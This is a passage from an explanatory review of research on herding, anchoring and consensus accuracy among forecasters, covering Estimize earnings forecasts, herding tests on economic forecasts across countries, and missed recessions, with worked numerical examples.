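Hiding the consensus doubles the average individual error, from 7.5 cents to 15, but reduces the error of the group's average to zero. When the consensus is visible, the first person's estimate enters the final average four times, once directly and once through each of the three later estimates. It makes up 55% of the average instead of 25%, so the other three people's estimates can't cancel her error.

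Da and Huang's data fit this explanation. In the three years of ordinary forecasts, errors in the early forecasts were more likely to persist in the late ones when more of the late forecasters had looked at the page. People who had looked also gave less varied forecasts, and the loss of variety outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

The people who looked at others' estimates didn't copy them more than the information justified, although Da and Huang call this behaviour herding. By their estimates, users who hadn't looked gave their private information about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their own forecasts most accurate, while users who had looked gave it about 1.2 times that weight. Looking therefore brought them closer to the best forecast they could make as individuals, and they could sensibly have relied on others' estimates even more. As in the theory of shared evidence,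 the consensus can suffer even if everyone acts sensibly.

#### How large the benefit was

Once blind users had made a forecast, the website showed them the full page, and they could revise their forecast immediately. Da and Huang compared the blind and revised forecasts for 13 companies in a pilot study. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

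The blind consensus won by small margins, though. For Apple, it missed by 7.44 cents and the revised consensus missed by 7.45. It lost on Gilead, a drug company, where it missed by 53.4 cents and the revised consensus missed by 50.5. The ten wins and the two losses each total 3.2 cents, so the average size of the miss hardly changed. The pilot shows that blind forecasts won more often, but not that someone who relied on them would have been much better off.

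Estimize was persuaded, and since November 2015 it has hidden other people's forecasts until a user has made her own. Da and Huang compared forecasts for the same 1,641 companies before and after the change. The Estimize consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before it and 64% of the time afterwards. If earnings had become easier to predict, Wall Street's forecasts should have improved too, so that is unlikely to explain the gain, but other changes at Estimize could have contributed.

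The improvement was largest where ten or fewer people had made forecasts, and could have been due to chance where more than 30 had. One early mistake probably matters less once many people have answered. But a larger panel wouldn't help in this way if everyone had seen the same number before anyone answered.

Da and Huang also found that the users whose forecasts others looked at most were no more accurate than anyone else. Other users still gave their own information less weight after seeing these people's forecasts, and the final consensus tended to move toward them.

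### Firms that moved away from the consensus

People who see a consensus don't always move towards it. *Do forecasters really care about consensus? (2021)* uses an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts in which the organisers controlled what participants learned about the consensus. With most forecasting data, an analyst has to assume that forecasters knew the consensus when they answered, and that assumption is much safer with this survey.

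The firms anti-herded, but did so less as inflation fell. The paper suggests that paying closer attention to inflation may be associated with overreacting to the consensus.

Firms have no obvious reason to try to stand out in an inflation survey, since it doesn't reward bold answers. A simpler explanation for forecasts that lean too far from the consensus is that managers trust their own information too much. Estimize users' forecasts also leaned too far from the consensus, but those users had a reason to be bold, because the website awarded points for beating Wall Street and gave disproportionately more for bold forecasts that came true. Trusting one's own information too much and trying to stand out can both produce such forecasts, so evidence of anti-herding doesn't show that anyone was trying to stand out.

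### Anchoring on a number

A number can influence people's estimates even when it is irrelevant to the question. In the classic demonstration, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

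Anchoring has held up well in replications. In the 2014 Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples of participants and found strong anchoring on all four questions they tried, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. However, the anchors weren't random. For example, some participants were told that the distance was more than 1,500 miles and others that it was less than 6,000 miles, so they could reasonably have taken the number as a hint.

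Experts show the effect too. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had estate agents inspect and value a house, and gave them information packs that differed in the asking price. Agents who saw a higher price gave higher valuations, though few named the price as a main consideration. Part of the adjustment may have been sensible, since an asking price carries some information about a house. But the agents' accounts of their valuations were a poor guide to what had influenced them, and researchers who say they ignored the date given by an earlier survey might be similarly mistaken.

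### Questions that take decades to settle

When people are randomly assigned to see or not see others' estimates, a difference between the two groups' answers is good evidence that seeing the estimates caused it. Survey results alone can't provide such evidence, because people who know about an earlier forecast may differ from people who don't in what they read, where they work and how much they think about the subject.

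It is harder to say how far these results apply to forecasts of distant technologies. The Zurich students learned the right answer a few minutes after their last attempt, and Estimize users learn it within the quarter, so both groups can find out whether they trust themselves or the crowd too much. Most of the participants also earned money or points for accuracy. A researcher who forecasts a milestone decades away gets neither the feedback nor the reward, which could make her rely more on a familiar number or leave her free to give any date she likes.

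The estimates that people see also differ in how recent they are. The Estimize consensus includes forecasts from the same quarter, and experts in a Delphi study see a summary of their own panel's latest answers. A survey respondent may instead remember a date predicted several years ago.

A survey team could measure the effect of seeing the previous survey's median date by showing it to a random half of its respondents. Suppose the previous median was 2060, and the half who saw it gave a median of 2050, while the others gave 2045. Seeing the date would then have moved the answers by about five years. The team could have this result within weeks, but nobody could tell which half was more accurate until the milestone arrived.

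## Economic forecasters: tests for herding

*Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) reports that a standard test found herding in professional forecasts for Russia from around January 1999, even though forecasters disagreed widely at the time. That month, five months after Russia defaulted on its debts, their predictions of its economic growth ranged from −3% to −11%.

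A narrow spread of forecasts would not prove herding, since economists share data and methods, as Rülke and colleagues point out. But actual growth figures soon become available, so a forecaster's errors should show whether she habitually adjusts her forecasts towards or away from the consensus.

### A test based on errors

Suppose the latest consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, and an economist's honest estimate is 3%. She thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below 3%. If she herds and publishes 2.5%, her forecast is still above the consensus, but it is more likely to be too low than too high. If she anti-herds and publishes 3.5%, her forecast is more likely to be too high. The reverse holds for someone whose honest estimate is below the consensus.

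Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, turned this idea into a test. Their statistic, *S*, is the average of two shares:

*S* = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that prove too high + share of forecasts below the consensus that prove too low)

Unbiased forecasts should give an *S* of about 0.5. Herding lowers *S* and anti-herding raises it. The consensus has to be one the forecasters could have known about, so analysts usually take it from the previous survey.

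Suppose 90 of 200 forecasts above the consensus prove too high, and 80 of 200 forecasts below it prove too low. Then *S* = (0.45 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.425, which points to herding. If the 400 forecasts were independent and unbiased, the standard deviation of *S* would be √[(1/200 + 1/200) / 16] = 0.025. The result is three standard deviations below 0.5, which would rarely happen by chance.

A surprise that affects all forecasters largely cancels out in *S*. Suppose oil prices collapse after the same 400 forecasts come out, and this raises growth. Now only 50 of the forecasts above the consensus are too high, but 120 of those below it are too low. The shares become 25% and 60%, and *S* is still 0.425 because one share fell by as much as the other rose. With real data the two changes may differ, so the cancellation is only approximate.

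Optimism that the whole panel shares cancels in the same way. Bernhardt and colleagues designed the test to handle shared optimism, shared information, and news that arrives between one forecast and the next. They applied it to stock analysts' earnings forecasts and found anti-herding, meaning that the forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of the analysts' private information.

### Growth forecasts in 45 countries

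In *Herding behavior of business cycle forecasters* (2016), the published version of the study that covers Russia, Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz conclude that forecasters of economic growth generally anti-herd, especially when they forecast next year's growth instead of this year's. The 2012 version gives results for each country. It uses 226,851 forecasts by 1,604 forecasters, which the firm Consensus Economics collected monthly up to the end of 2011 and published with the forecasters' names. The researchers compared each forecast with the previous month's consensus, excluding that forecaster's own contribution.

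The table shows *S* for eight of the 45 countries.

| Country | *S* for this year's growth | *S* for next year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.598 | 0.607 |
| United States | 0.551 | 0.535 |
| United Kingdom | 0.543 | 0.599 |
| Germany | 0.525 | 0.505 |
| Italy | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| Mexico | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Turkey | 0.456 | 0.467 |
| Estonia | 0.428 | 0.419 |

For this year's growth, the researchers' full table marks 19 countries as significantly above 0.5 and 10 as significantly below it. For next year's growth, the numbers are 29 and 6. (Their text gives slightly different counts.)

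Most of these effects are small. An *S* of 0.55 means that about 55% of forecasts, rather than 50%, miss the outcome on the side away from the consensus. The evidence is also weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The reported margins of error match the formula for independent forecasts, but the 7,516 forecasts of current-year UK growth cover at most 23 calendar years. A forecaster who submits the same number six months in a row is also counted six times, although she may have made only one judgement.

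#### Crises

The countries with a low *S* were mostly emerging economies. Rülke and colleagues found that income per head did not explain this, but that crises might. Their index counts how many of six kinds of crisis, such as a banking crisis or a currency crash, a country has in a given year. *S* averaged about 0.57 when there was no crisis and fell by about 0.07 for each crisis, so two in the same year would take it below 0.5.

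Their explanation is that forecasters move closer to the consensus when the future is especially uncertain, because people forgive a mistake that everyone made. That is plausible, but the index explained only about 1% of the variation in *S*, and recessions had no statistically significant effect. The abstract of the 2016 version reports only "some evidence" that anti-herding weakens when uncertainty is high.

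Forecasters who anchor on their own previous forecasts could also produce a low *S* in turbulent times. Suppose bad news arrives one year, and everyone lowers their forecast by half as much as they should. Of 100 forecasts, 90 are now below last month's consensus, but growth turns out so low that none of them is too low. The other 10 are above the consensus, and all of them are too high. The next year, the news is good, and everyone raises their forecast by half as much as they should. Now 90 forecasts are above last month's consensus and none of them is too high, while the 10 below it are all too low.

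In either year alone, *S* is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. But over the two years together, only 10 of the 100 forecasts above the consensus were too high and only 10 of the 100 below it were too low, so *S* is 0.1. This looks like extreme herding, even though the forecasters ignored one another. A country with frequent crises has more of these sharp turns. Rülke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data why *S* falls in a crisis.

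### Other markets

Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann found anti-herding in forecasts of oil prices, emerging-market exchange rates, and housing starts in Canada, Japan and the United States. However, Bewley and Fiebig found herding among about half of the interest-rate forecasters they studied.

*Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists twenty studies of economic and business forecasters. Six of the seven published by 2003 report some form of herding, while all seven from 2010 to 2013 report anti-herding. The methods changed between the two periods, as several of the later studies used a test that Bernhardt and colleagues published in 2006. The forecasters' behavior may also have changed.

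Some of the earlier studies also used "herding" to mean something different. For example, McNees found in 1989 that forecasters sometimes adjusted their models' output in ways that made their forecasts more alike. Clements notes that this could be a sensible response to information that all the forecasters had but their models did not include.

### Who strays from the consensus

If reputation affects forecasts, forecasters with different reputations should forecast differently. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. He concluded that reputation influenced their forecasts. A newcomer might stay near the consensus to avoid looking incompetent, while a well-known forecaster's reputation can survive an error that others didn't make.

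Lamont used a survey by the magazine *Business Week*, which printed the forecasters' names. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested his result on the bank's own survey and contradicted it. The paper suggests that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both results. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, because the Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast. The surveys may also differ in who takes part and what they ask, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of anonymity.

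Publishing forecasters' names could push their forecasts toward the consensus or away from it. Rülke and colleagues point out that a named forecaster has more to gain from an extreme forecast that comes true, but also more reason to stay near the consensus if she hasn't had time to update her forecast properly. A comparison of named and anonymous panels would show only which effect was larger.

#### Stock analysts' careers

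In a 2000 paper, Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate earnings forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if leaving it put their jobs at greater risk.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that experienced analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts. Analysts who had been more accurate in the past, worked for larger brokerages, or followed fewer industries were also more likely to do so. Some of these analysts may simply have better information, which should lead them to disagree with the consensus more often, whether or not they worry about their jobs.

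#### Employers

Laster and colleagues tested their publicity model on the Blue Chip survey of American forecasters. Forecasters whose employers had the most to gain from publicity, such as independent forecasting firms, made the forecasts furthest from the consensus. A small forecasting firm may depend on a newspaper reporting that it alone predicted a recession, while a bank has other ways to attract customers.

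This pattern fits the idea that some forecasters exaggerate to get attention, but it could also arise without exaggeration. Forecasters with unusual views may prefer to work for themselves, and independent firms may use unusual models.

### One set of forecasters, two verdicts

In the European Central Bank working paper *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt applied several tests to the same forecasts and got contradictory answers. Their data cover nine currencies against the US dollar, with some series starting in the mid-1990s and all ending in 2024. For most of the currencies, an average of around 40 forecasters took part at a time, many of them from investment banks.

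Two of the tests look at each forecaster separately:

- The revision test checks whether she tends to lower her forecast after being above the consensus and raise it after being below. If she does, the test indicates herding.
- The error test checks whether her forecast tends to be too high when it is above the consensus and too low when it is below. If it does, the test indicates anti-herding. This is *S* in the form of a regression.

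For the revision test, Allayioti and Garratt used two versions of the consensus. The current consensus is the average of forecasts made at the same time as the forecaster's own, and she may not have seen it. The lagged consensus comes from an earlier survey, so she could have known it.

The table shows the percentage of forecasters with each result, averaged across currencies and forecast horizons.

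| Test | Herding | Anti-herding | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision test, current consensus | 88% | less than 1% | 12% |
| Revision test, lagged consensus | 46% | 2% | 53% |
| Error test | 2% | 50% | 49% |

These are averages of the figures in the paper's tables. The paper's text gives different figures for the error test, 31% anti-herding and 18% herding. The results with the lagged consensus cover only forecasts one and three months ahead.

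Almost all currency forecasters appear to herd in the first row, while half appear to do the opposite in the last. *S* itself was above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters. Allayioti and Garratt find no robust evidence of herding. They conclude that the forecasts differ mainly because of noise and differing views, and that forecasters have some tendency to anti-herd.

### How noise can look like both

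Clements had already shown that the revision test and the error test can contradict each other when no forecaster reacts to the others. Suppose the best possible forecast of growth is 2%, and every economist on a panel would publish that number without random errors. One economist has a hunch or mistypes a figure, and publishes 2.5%.

Her next error is as likely to be negative as positive, so on average her next forecast will be 2%. That would move her from above the consensus towards it, which the revision test counts as herding. But growth is equally likely to be above or below 2%, so her forecast of 2.5% will probably prove too high. The error test counts a forecast that is both above the consensus and too high as anti-herding.

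In Clements's model, the slope of the regression has the same form in both tests:

slope = −*V* / (*V* + *N*)

*V* is the variance of the noise. *N* is the variance of everything else that separates a forecast from the lagged consensus, such as new information, and it differs somewhat between the tests. Without noise the slope is zero, so both tests correctly show no herding or anti-herding. If *V* and *N* are equal, the slope is −0.5, which counts as herding in the revision test and as anti-herding in the error test.

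The noise doesn't have to be large to affect *S*. Suppose the noise, the new information and the unpredictable part of growth are all normally distributed, and the noise has half the standard deviation of each of the other two. *S* is then about 0.56. This is close to the 0.57 that Rülke and colleagues found in countries without a crisis, so noise alone could produce a result like theirs.

#### Where noise comes from

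Clements uses "noise" to mean any difference between forecasters that doesn't come from useful private information. Forecasters may, for example, use different models or give their own information the wrong weight. Some may deliberately forecast high inflation because their employers would suffer more from an unexpected rise than from an unexpected fall.

Lasting differences in outlook can also distort *S* when an analyst pools forecasts from a whole panel. Suppose half the forecasters are always optimistic and half are always pessimistic. The optimists are usually above the consensus, and 60% of their forecasts prove too high. The pessimists are usually below it, and 60% of theirs prove too low. *S* is then about 0.6, though nobody is trying to stand out. The test still works when the panel as a whole is too optimistic, but not when its members have opposite biases.

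#### Why the choice of consensus matters

The results for the current consensus have a simpler explanation. Everyone in a survey round has seen the same public news, so a forecaster differs from that round's average only because of her private information and her noise. In Clements's model, neither affects her next forecast of the same outcome, because by then she has seen newer data. On average, her next revision removes the whole gap between her forecast and the consensus, so the slope is −1 even without noise or herding.

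Allayioti and Garratt combined the forecasters for each currency and found slopes with the current consensus ranging from −0.75 to −0.97, close to what the model predicts for forecasters who ignore each other.

Their combined slopes with the lagged consensus were also strongly negative, from −0.83 to −0.91, which seems to support herding. However, the method they used to combine forecasters removes movements that all the forecasts share, so it probably compares each forecaster with the current average even when the regression uses a lagged consensus.

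#### The same pattern in American forecasts

Clements applied the tests to forecasts of US inflation and output growth from the Philadelphia survey, with about 150 forecasters at each horizon. The revision test found herding among about 60% of the inflation forecasters. The error test found anti-herding among about half of the inflation forecasters, and *S* was above 0.5 for more than 80% of them. These groups overlap, and a forecaster can't be both imitating the others and trying to differ from them, but noise would produce both results.

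Clements used a third test, which noise doesn't distort. It checks whether the level of the old consensus helps to predict a forecaster's next position relative to the consensus, after controlling for the forecaster's previous position. He found an effect for relatively few forecasters. Many of the people tested had made a few dozen forecasts or fewer, so the test could have missed weak herding, but the results were similar when he included only those with at least 30 forecasts.

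Even this test can go wrong if forecasters have out-of-date or imperfect information. The consensus then contains information they lack, so it helps predict their later forecasts even if they never look at it. Such gaps are common. In July 2012, only 24 of the 68 British forecasters in the Consensus Economics survey sent updated figures. Rülke and colleagues also cite a questionnaire in which about 60% of forecasters on a European Central Bank panel said they updated their growth forecasts quarterly or less often.

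### What survives the objection

Noise raises *S*, so it can't explain why *S* was below 0.5 in countries such as Turkey and Estonia. Some other effect must have lowered *S* by more than any noise raised it. The cause may have been herding, or forecasters anchoring on their own earlier forecasts.

Noise can also hide herding. Suppose forecasters put a weight of 0.2 on the old consensus and 0.8 on their own estimates. If the noise in their forecasts has a standard deviation 40% as large as that of the gap between their own estimates and the consensus, the two effects cancel and *S* is 0.5, again assuming normal distributions. So an *S* of 0.5 or higher doesn't rule out herding.

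The evidence about who strays from the consensus varies in strength. Lamont's older forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts, which could simply mean that their forecasts contained more noise. Noise explains the behavior of Clement and Tse's bold analysts less well, because those analysts had been more accurate than others in the past. Hong, Kubik and Solomon's evidence on job losses doesn't depend on a herding test. It shows that inexperienced analysts had a reason to stay near the consensus, but not how much this changed their forecasts.

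The anti-herding results are weak evidence that forecasters seek publicity. *S* was high for most inflation forecasters even in the Philadelphia survey, which is anonymous. Some may have submitted forecasts they had already published under their own names, but they may also have trusted their own information too much, as Estimize users did. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically over-react to their own news, while the consensus under-reacts to the average forecaster's news.

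Individual forecasters can over-react to new information even while their consensus under-reacts. Suppose each member of a large panel has a different, unreliable clue that growth will be higher than expected. Each clue justifies raising a forecast by 20% of the increase it suggests, but everyone raises theirs by 30%, so each person over-reacts. Because the errors in the clues are independent, their average is very reliable and would justify raising the consensus by nearly 100% of the increase it suggests. But each forecaster knows only her own clue, so the consensus rises by only 30%.

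## Economic forecasters: when the consensus is accurate and when it fails

Researchers can often compare economic forecasts with outcomes, so they can check how accurate a panel's average is, whether or not its members herd. The simple average is hard to beat in ordinary times, but it almost never predicts a recession a year ahead.

### Why equal weights do well

In 1969 Bates and Granger showed that a combination of two forecasts can have a smaller error than either of them. Their method gives more weight to the forecaster with the better record. Suppose Anna's errors have a variance of 1, Ben's have a variance of 2, and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. The best combination gives Anna's forecast two-thirds of the weight and Ben's one-third, and its errors have a variance of about 0.67.

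| Weight on Anna | Weight on Ben | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (the best weights) | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 (the best weights, swapped) | 2/3 | 1.00 |

Someone who knows exactly how good Anna and Ben are can reduce the variance by 11% compared with equal weights, but mixing them up increases it by 33%.

Such mix-ups are likely because most forecasters' records are short. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) uses two American surveys in which the median forecaster took part for about 16 quarters. The problem gets worse when forecasters' errors are correlated. If Anna's and Ben's errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives Anna a weight of 160% and Ben −60%, and a slightly different correlation would change these weights a lot.

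Clemen reviewed two decades of research in 1989 and found that simple averages of forecasts often did as well as more elaborate combinations. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested alternatives to the simple average on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, including dropping extreme forecasts and weighting people by past performance. Few of the methods beat the simple average for growth or unemployment. More did for inflation, though testing many methods will also turn up some that win by luck.

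*Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* is more favourable to unequal weights. It reports that they work on the European survey, even with many forecasters, as long as every weight is positive and the weights add up to one, which rules out weights like Ben's −60%.

Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, found that the simple average also beat the best forecasts from statistical models for most of the economic variables and horizons they studied.

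#### How much the average gains

The identity linking a panel's error to its dispersion gives a rough estimate of how much more accurate the panel is than a typical member. The table applies it to figures that Bordalo and colleagues report for forecasts about a year ahead in the Philadelphia survey. Errors are root mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| Variable | Typical forecaster's error | Error of the mean | Reduction |
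|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of state and local government spending | 1.47 | 1.14 | 22% |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.22 | 1.10 | 10% |
| Economic growth | 1.90 | 1.73 | 9% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.81 | 0.76 | 7% |
| Three-month interest rate | 1.36 | 1.29 | 6% |

For most of these variables the gain is modest because the forecasters make very similar errors. By the variance formula, the survey's 40 or so growth forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

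The average forecast is still a better choice than last year's most accurate forecaster. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) cites evidence that the most accurate forecasters in one period are no more likely than others to be among the most accurate in the next.

### Missed recessions

Loungani (2001) found that economists had predicted two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year ahead. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended the work to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which gave 153 recessions, or 12% of country-years. It counted a recession as foreseen if the mean growth forecast from Consensus Economics was below zero.

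| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Share of predicted recessions that happened | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 0.4 points |

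In October of the recession year, the consensus still forecast growth in 35 cases. In the April before the recession year, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed 147 of the recessions and the consensus missed 148. The two sets of errors had a correlation above 0.9, so checking one forecast against the other would have helped very little.

However, the 153 recessions are far from independent tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009, after the same financial crisis. A forecaster who missed that crisis would have missed most of the 40.

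#### How good forecasters can miss every recession

Suppose growth is normally 2%, and three pieces of news arrive before the end of the year. Each is equally likely to raise or lower growth by one percentage point. The best possible forecast therefore starts at 2%, but in one year out of eight all three pieces are bad and growth is −1%.

In those years the best forecast falls from 2% to 1%, then to 0%, and reaches −1% only with the last piece of news. A researcher who later looks only at the recession years will find that forecasters always started out too optimistic and then cut their forecasts repeatedly, even though they responded promptly to each piece of news and made the best forecast possible at the time.

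An and colleagues' method has a similar problem, since it selects years by how badly they turned out. Efficient forecasts would also fall step by step in years chosen this way, so the gradual cuts before recessions are not, on their own, the clear sign of forecast smoothing that An and colleagues take them to be.

A mean forecast can also hide a high risk of recession. If an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, her mean forecast is growth of 1.5%. If the recession came, An and colleagues would count her forecast as a miss, even though she thought a recession was more than twice as likely as usual.

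An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may also avoid predicting a recession because a false alarm may harm them more than a correct warning would help them. But forecasters miss booms as well. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 points too low. Fear of a false alarm about a recession wouldn't explain that, so An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information as the explanation.

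### The recession that didn't come

In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the probability of a US recession within twelve months at 63% on average, and in January 2023 they put it at 61%. The economy instead grew in every quarter of 2023, by about 2.5% over the year according to the first official estimate.

A forecast of 63% for something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get. But a single miss is weak evidence of bad calibration.

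The economists shared plenty of evidence. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates faster than it had in four decades, and sharp increases had often come before recessions. That could have led them all to the same mistake without any copying. Some may also have found it safer to predict a recession once so many others had.

In the same survey, the estimated probability of a recession rose from 22% in January 2025 to 45% in April, after President Trump announced large tariffs, then fell to 33% by July. Output fell slightly in the first quarter and grew in the next two. The April estimate was hardly a false alarm, because the economists never thought a recession more likely than not, but the episode shows how quickly a consensus can move after a highly visible shock.

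### Do revisions predict later revisions?

In 1987 Nordhaus proposed testing for slow updating by checking whether one revision to a forecast helps predict the next. It shouldn't if the forecast is good, because a good forecast already includes everything the forecaster knows. Only news should change it, and nobody can predict in which direction. If forecasters who cut a forecast tend to cut it again, they could have made part of the second cut with the first.

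An and colleagues applied the test to all 1,306 country-years in their data. They compared the change in the consensus from October to the following April with the change from that April to the next October. For every point that forecasters cut in the first period, they cut another 0.35 points on average in the second. The figure was 0.29 for advanced economies and 0.38 for emerging ones.

This is better evidence of slow updating than the gradual cuts before recessions, because it doesn't depend on picking out bad years. An and colleagues also estimated the effect for recession years alone. The estimate was only 0.09, and the true effect could have been zero, so they conclude that forecasters don't update slowly in recessions. The estimate is too imprecise for such a strong conclusion, and it again relies on years chosen with hindsight.

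The 0.35 figure can be used to estimate roughly how much slow updating contributes to missed recessions. Between October and April, forecasters cut their forecasts for recession years by an average of 2.8 points. A reader who knew the pattern would have expected a further cut of about 1 point, half of the 2-point error that remained in April. The pattern would have been little help a year earlier, because forecasters had not yet made most of the cuts that could have served as a warning.

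### The weight on old information

Coibion and Gorodnichenko compared revisions with errors. Suppose that each new consensus is a mixture of the best available forecast and the previous consensus, with a weight of *λ* on the previous one:

new consensus = (1 − *λ*) × best forecast + *λ* × previous consensus

A little rearranging gives

best forecast − new consensus = [*λ* / (1 − *λ*)] × (new consensus − previous consensus).

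The actual outcome differs from the best forecast only by an unpredictable error. So Coibion and Gorodnichenko could estimate

outcome − new consensus = *c* + *β* × (new consensus − previous consensus) + unpredictable error,

where *c* is a constant and *β* stands for *λ* / (1 − *λ*). If forecasters fully use new information, *β* is zero. If *β* is positive, the consensus moves in the right direction but not far enough.

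For American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, they found that *β* was 1.23, which makes *λ* = 1.23 / 2.23, or about 0.55. Suppose the consensus was 2% and new information justifies a forecast of 4%. With this *λ*, the consensus rises only to 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.9%, which is less than half of the justified increase.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.50, so a *λ* anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7 fits the data reasonably well. The published version of the study, from 2015, gives almost the same *β* for inflation and an average of about 0.7 across 13 economic variables, according to Bordalo and colleagues. That average implies a *λ* of about 0.4.

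#### Why the weight might be so high

In one model, forecasters update only occasionally but learn everything when they do. A *λ* of 0.55 would then mean that 55% of them ignore all news in a given quarter, and that each updates about every six or seven months. This can't be literally true, because only about 5% of forecasters in the data used by Bordalo and colleagues left their inflation forecast unchanged from one quarter to the next.

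In another model, forecasters update constantly, but each sees only a noisy signal and sensibly adjusts her forecast only part of the way towards it. Averaging the forecasts cancels the noise but leaves the partial adjustment, so the consensus responds slowly to news even though each forecaster makes the best use of what she knows.

Forecasters might also revise their forecasts slowly on purpose. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that the same equation holds if forecasters know the best forecast but dislike changing their published numbers, perhaps because clients want a consistent story. In that case, *β* measures how much they dislike making changes. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2024) found that professional inflation forecasts stay unchanged for a while and then jump, and they argue that published forecasts may differ from what forecasters believe.

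Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation is the main reason, because they found similar results for consumers, who have no clients to please. But the equation can't rule out herding, because it also exactly fits a panel whose members copy the panel's previous average, with *λ* as the weight they put on that average.

### Slow together, jumpy alone

Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on the consensus and on individual forecasts, using 22 series from the Philadelphia and Blue Chip surveys. A negative *β* means forecasters revise their forecasts too much. The consensus *β* was positive in 17 series, and the individual *β* was negative in 14. The table shows five series from the Philadelphia survey.

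| Variable | Consensus *β* | Individual *β* |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Economic growth | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

The consensus growth forecast moved too little in response to news, even though individual forecasters, on average, revised theirs too much. This can happen when each forecaster overreacts to her own information and doesn't see anyone else's. In about three out of four quarters, fewer than 80% of growth forecasters revised in the same direction, which suggests that they were responding to different news.

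Random data-entry mistakes would also make the individual *β* negative. If a forecaster types a number that is too high, her revision looks too large and her forecast proves too high. Bordalo and colleagues tested for this by comparing revisions at one horizon with errors at another, and still found overreaction. But this test wouldn't catch a mistake that affected all of a forecaster's numbers.

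Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied individual answers to American and European surveys and concluded that people significantly underreact to news rather than overreact. He also found that they seem to anchor on a long-run average or some other prominent number. The two studies disagree about individuals, but both are compatible with a consensus that reacts slowly to news.

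### Last month's data and last month's average

In 2009, Campbell and Sharpe found that experts' consensus forecasts of monthly American data releases were biased towards the values released in previous months.

Suppose retail sales grew by 1% last month, and the best forecast for this month is growth of 0.2%. If forecasters put a quarter of the weight on last month's figure, the consensus will be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4%. Anyone who knows about this bias can expect sales growth to come in about 0.2 percentage points below the consensus. Campbell and Sharpe found that bond traders behaved as if they knew about it, because bond yields responded only to the part of each surprise that the bias could not predict.

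The anchor here is a published statistic, so the experts could all have made the same mistake without seeing each other's forecasts. In a 2002 paper, Gallo, Granger and Jeon studied a different anchor, the panel's own average. They modelled each new forecast as a mixture of the forecaster's previous number and last month's published consensus, and found imitation among members of the Consensus Economics survey. They warned that imitation could lead the panel to converge on the wrong value.

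Suppose three forecasters predict growth of 1%, 2% and 6%, and no news arrives. Each month, everyone moves halfway to last month's average.

| | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Month 2 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Month 3 | 2.5% | 2.75% | 3.75% | 3.0% |
| Month 4 | 2.75% | 2.88% | 3.38% | 3.0% |

By the fourth month, the forecasters almost agree, but they have learned nothing new since the first. A reader could easily mistake the shrinking spread of forecasts for growing certainty.

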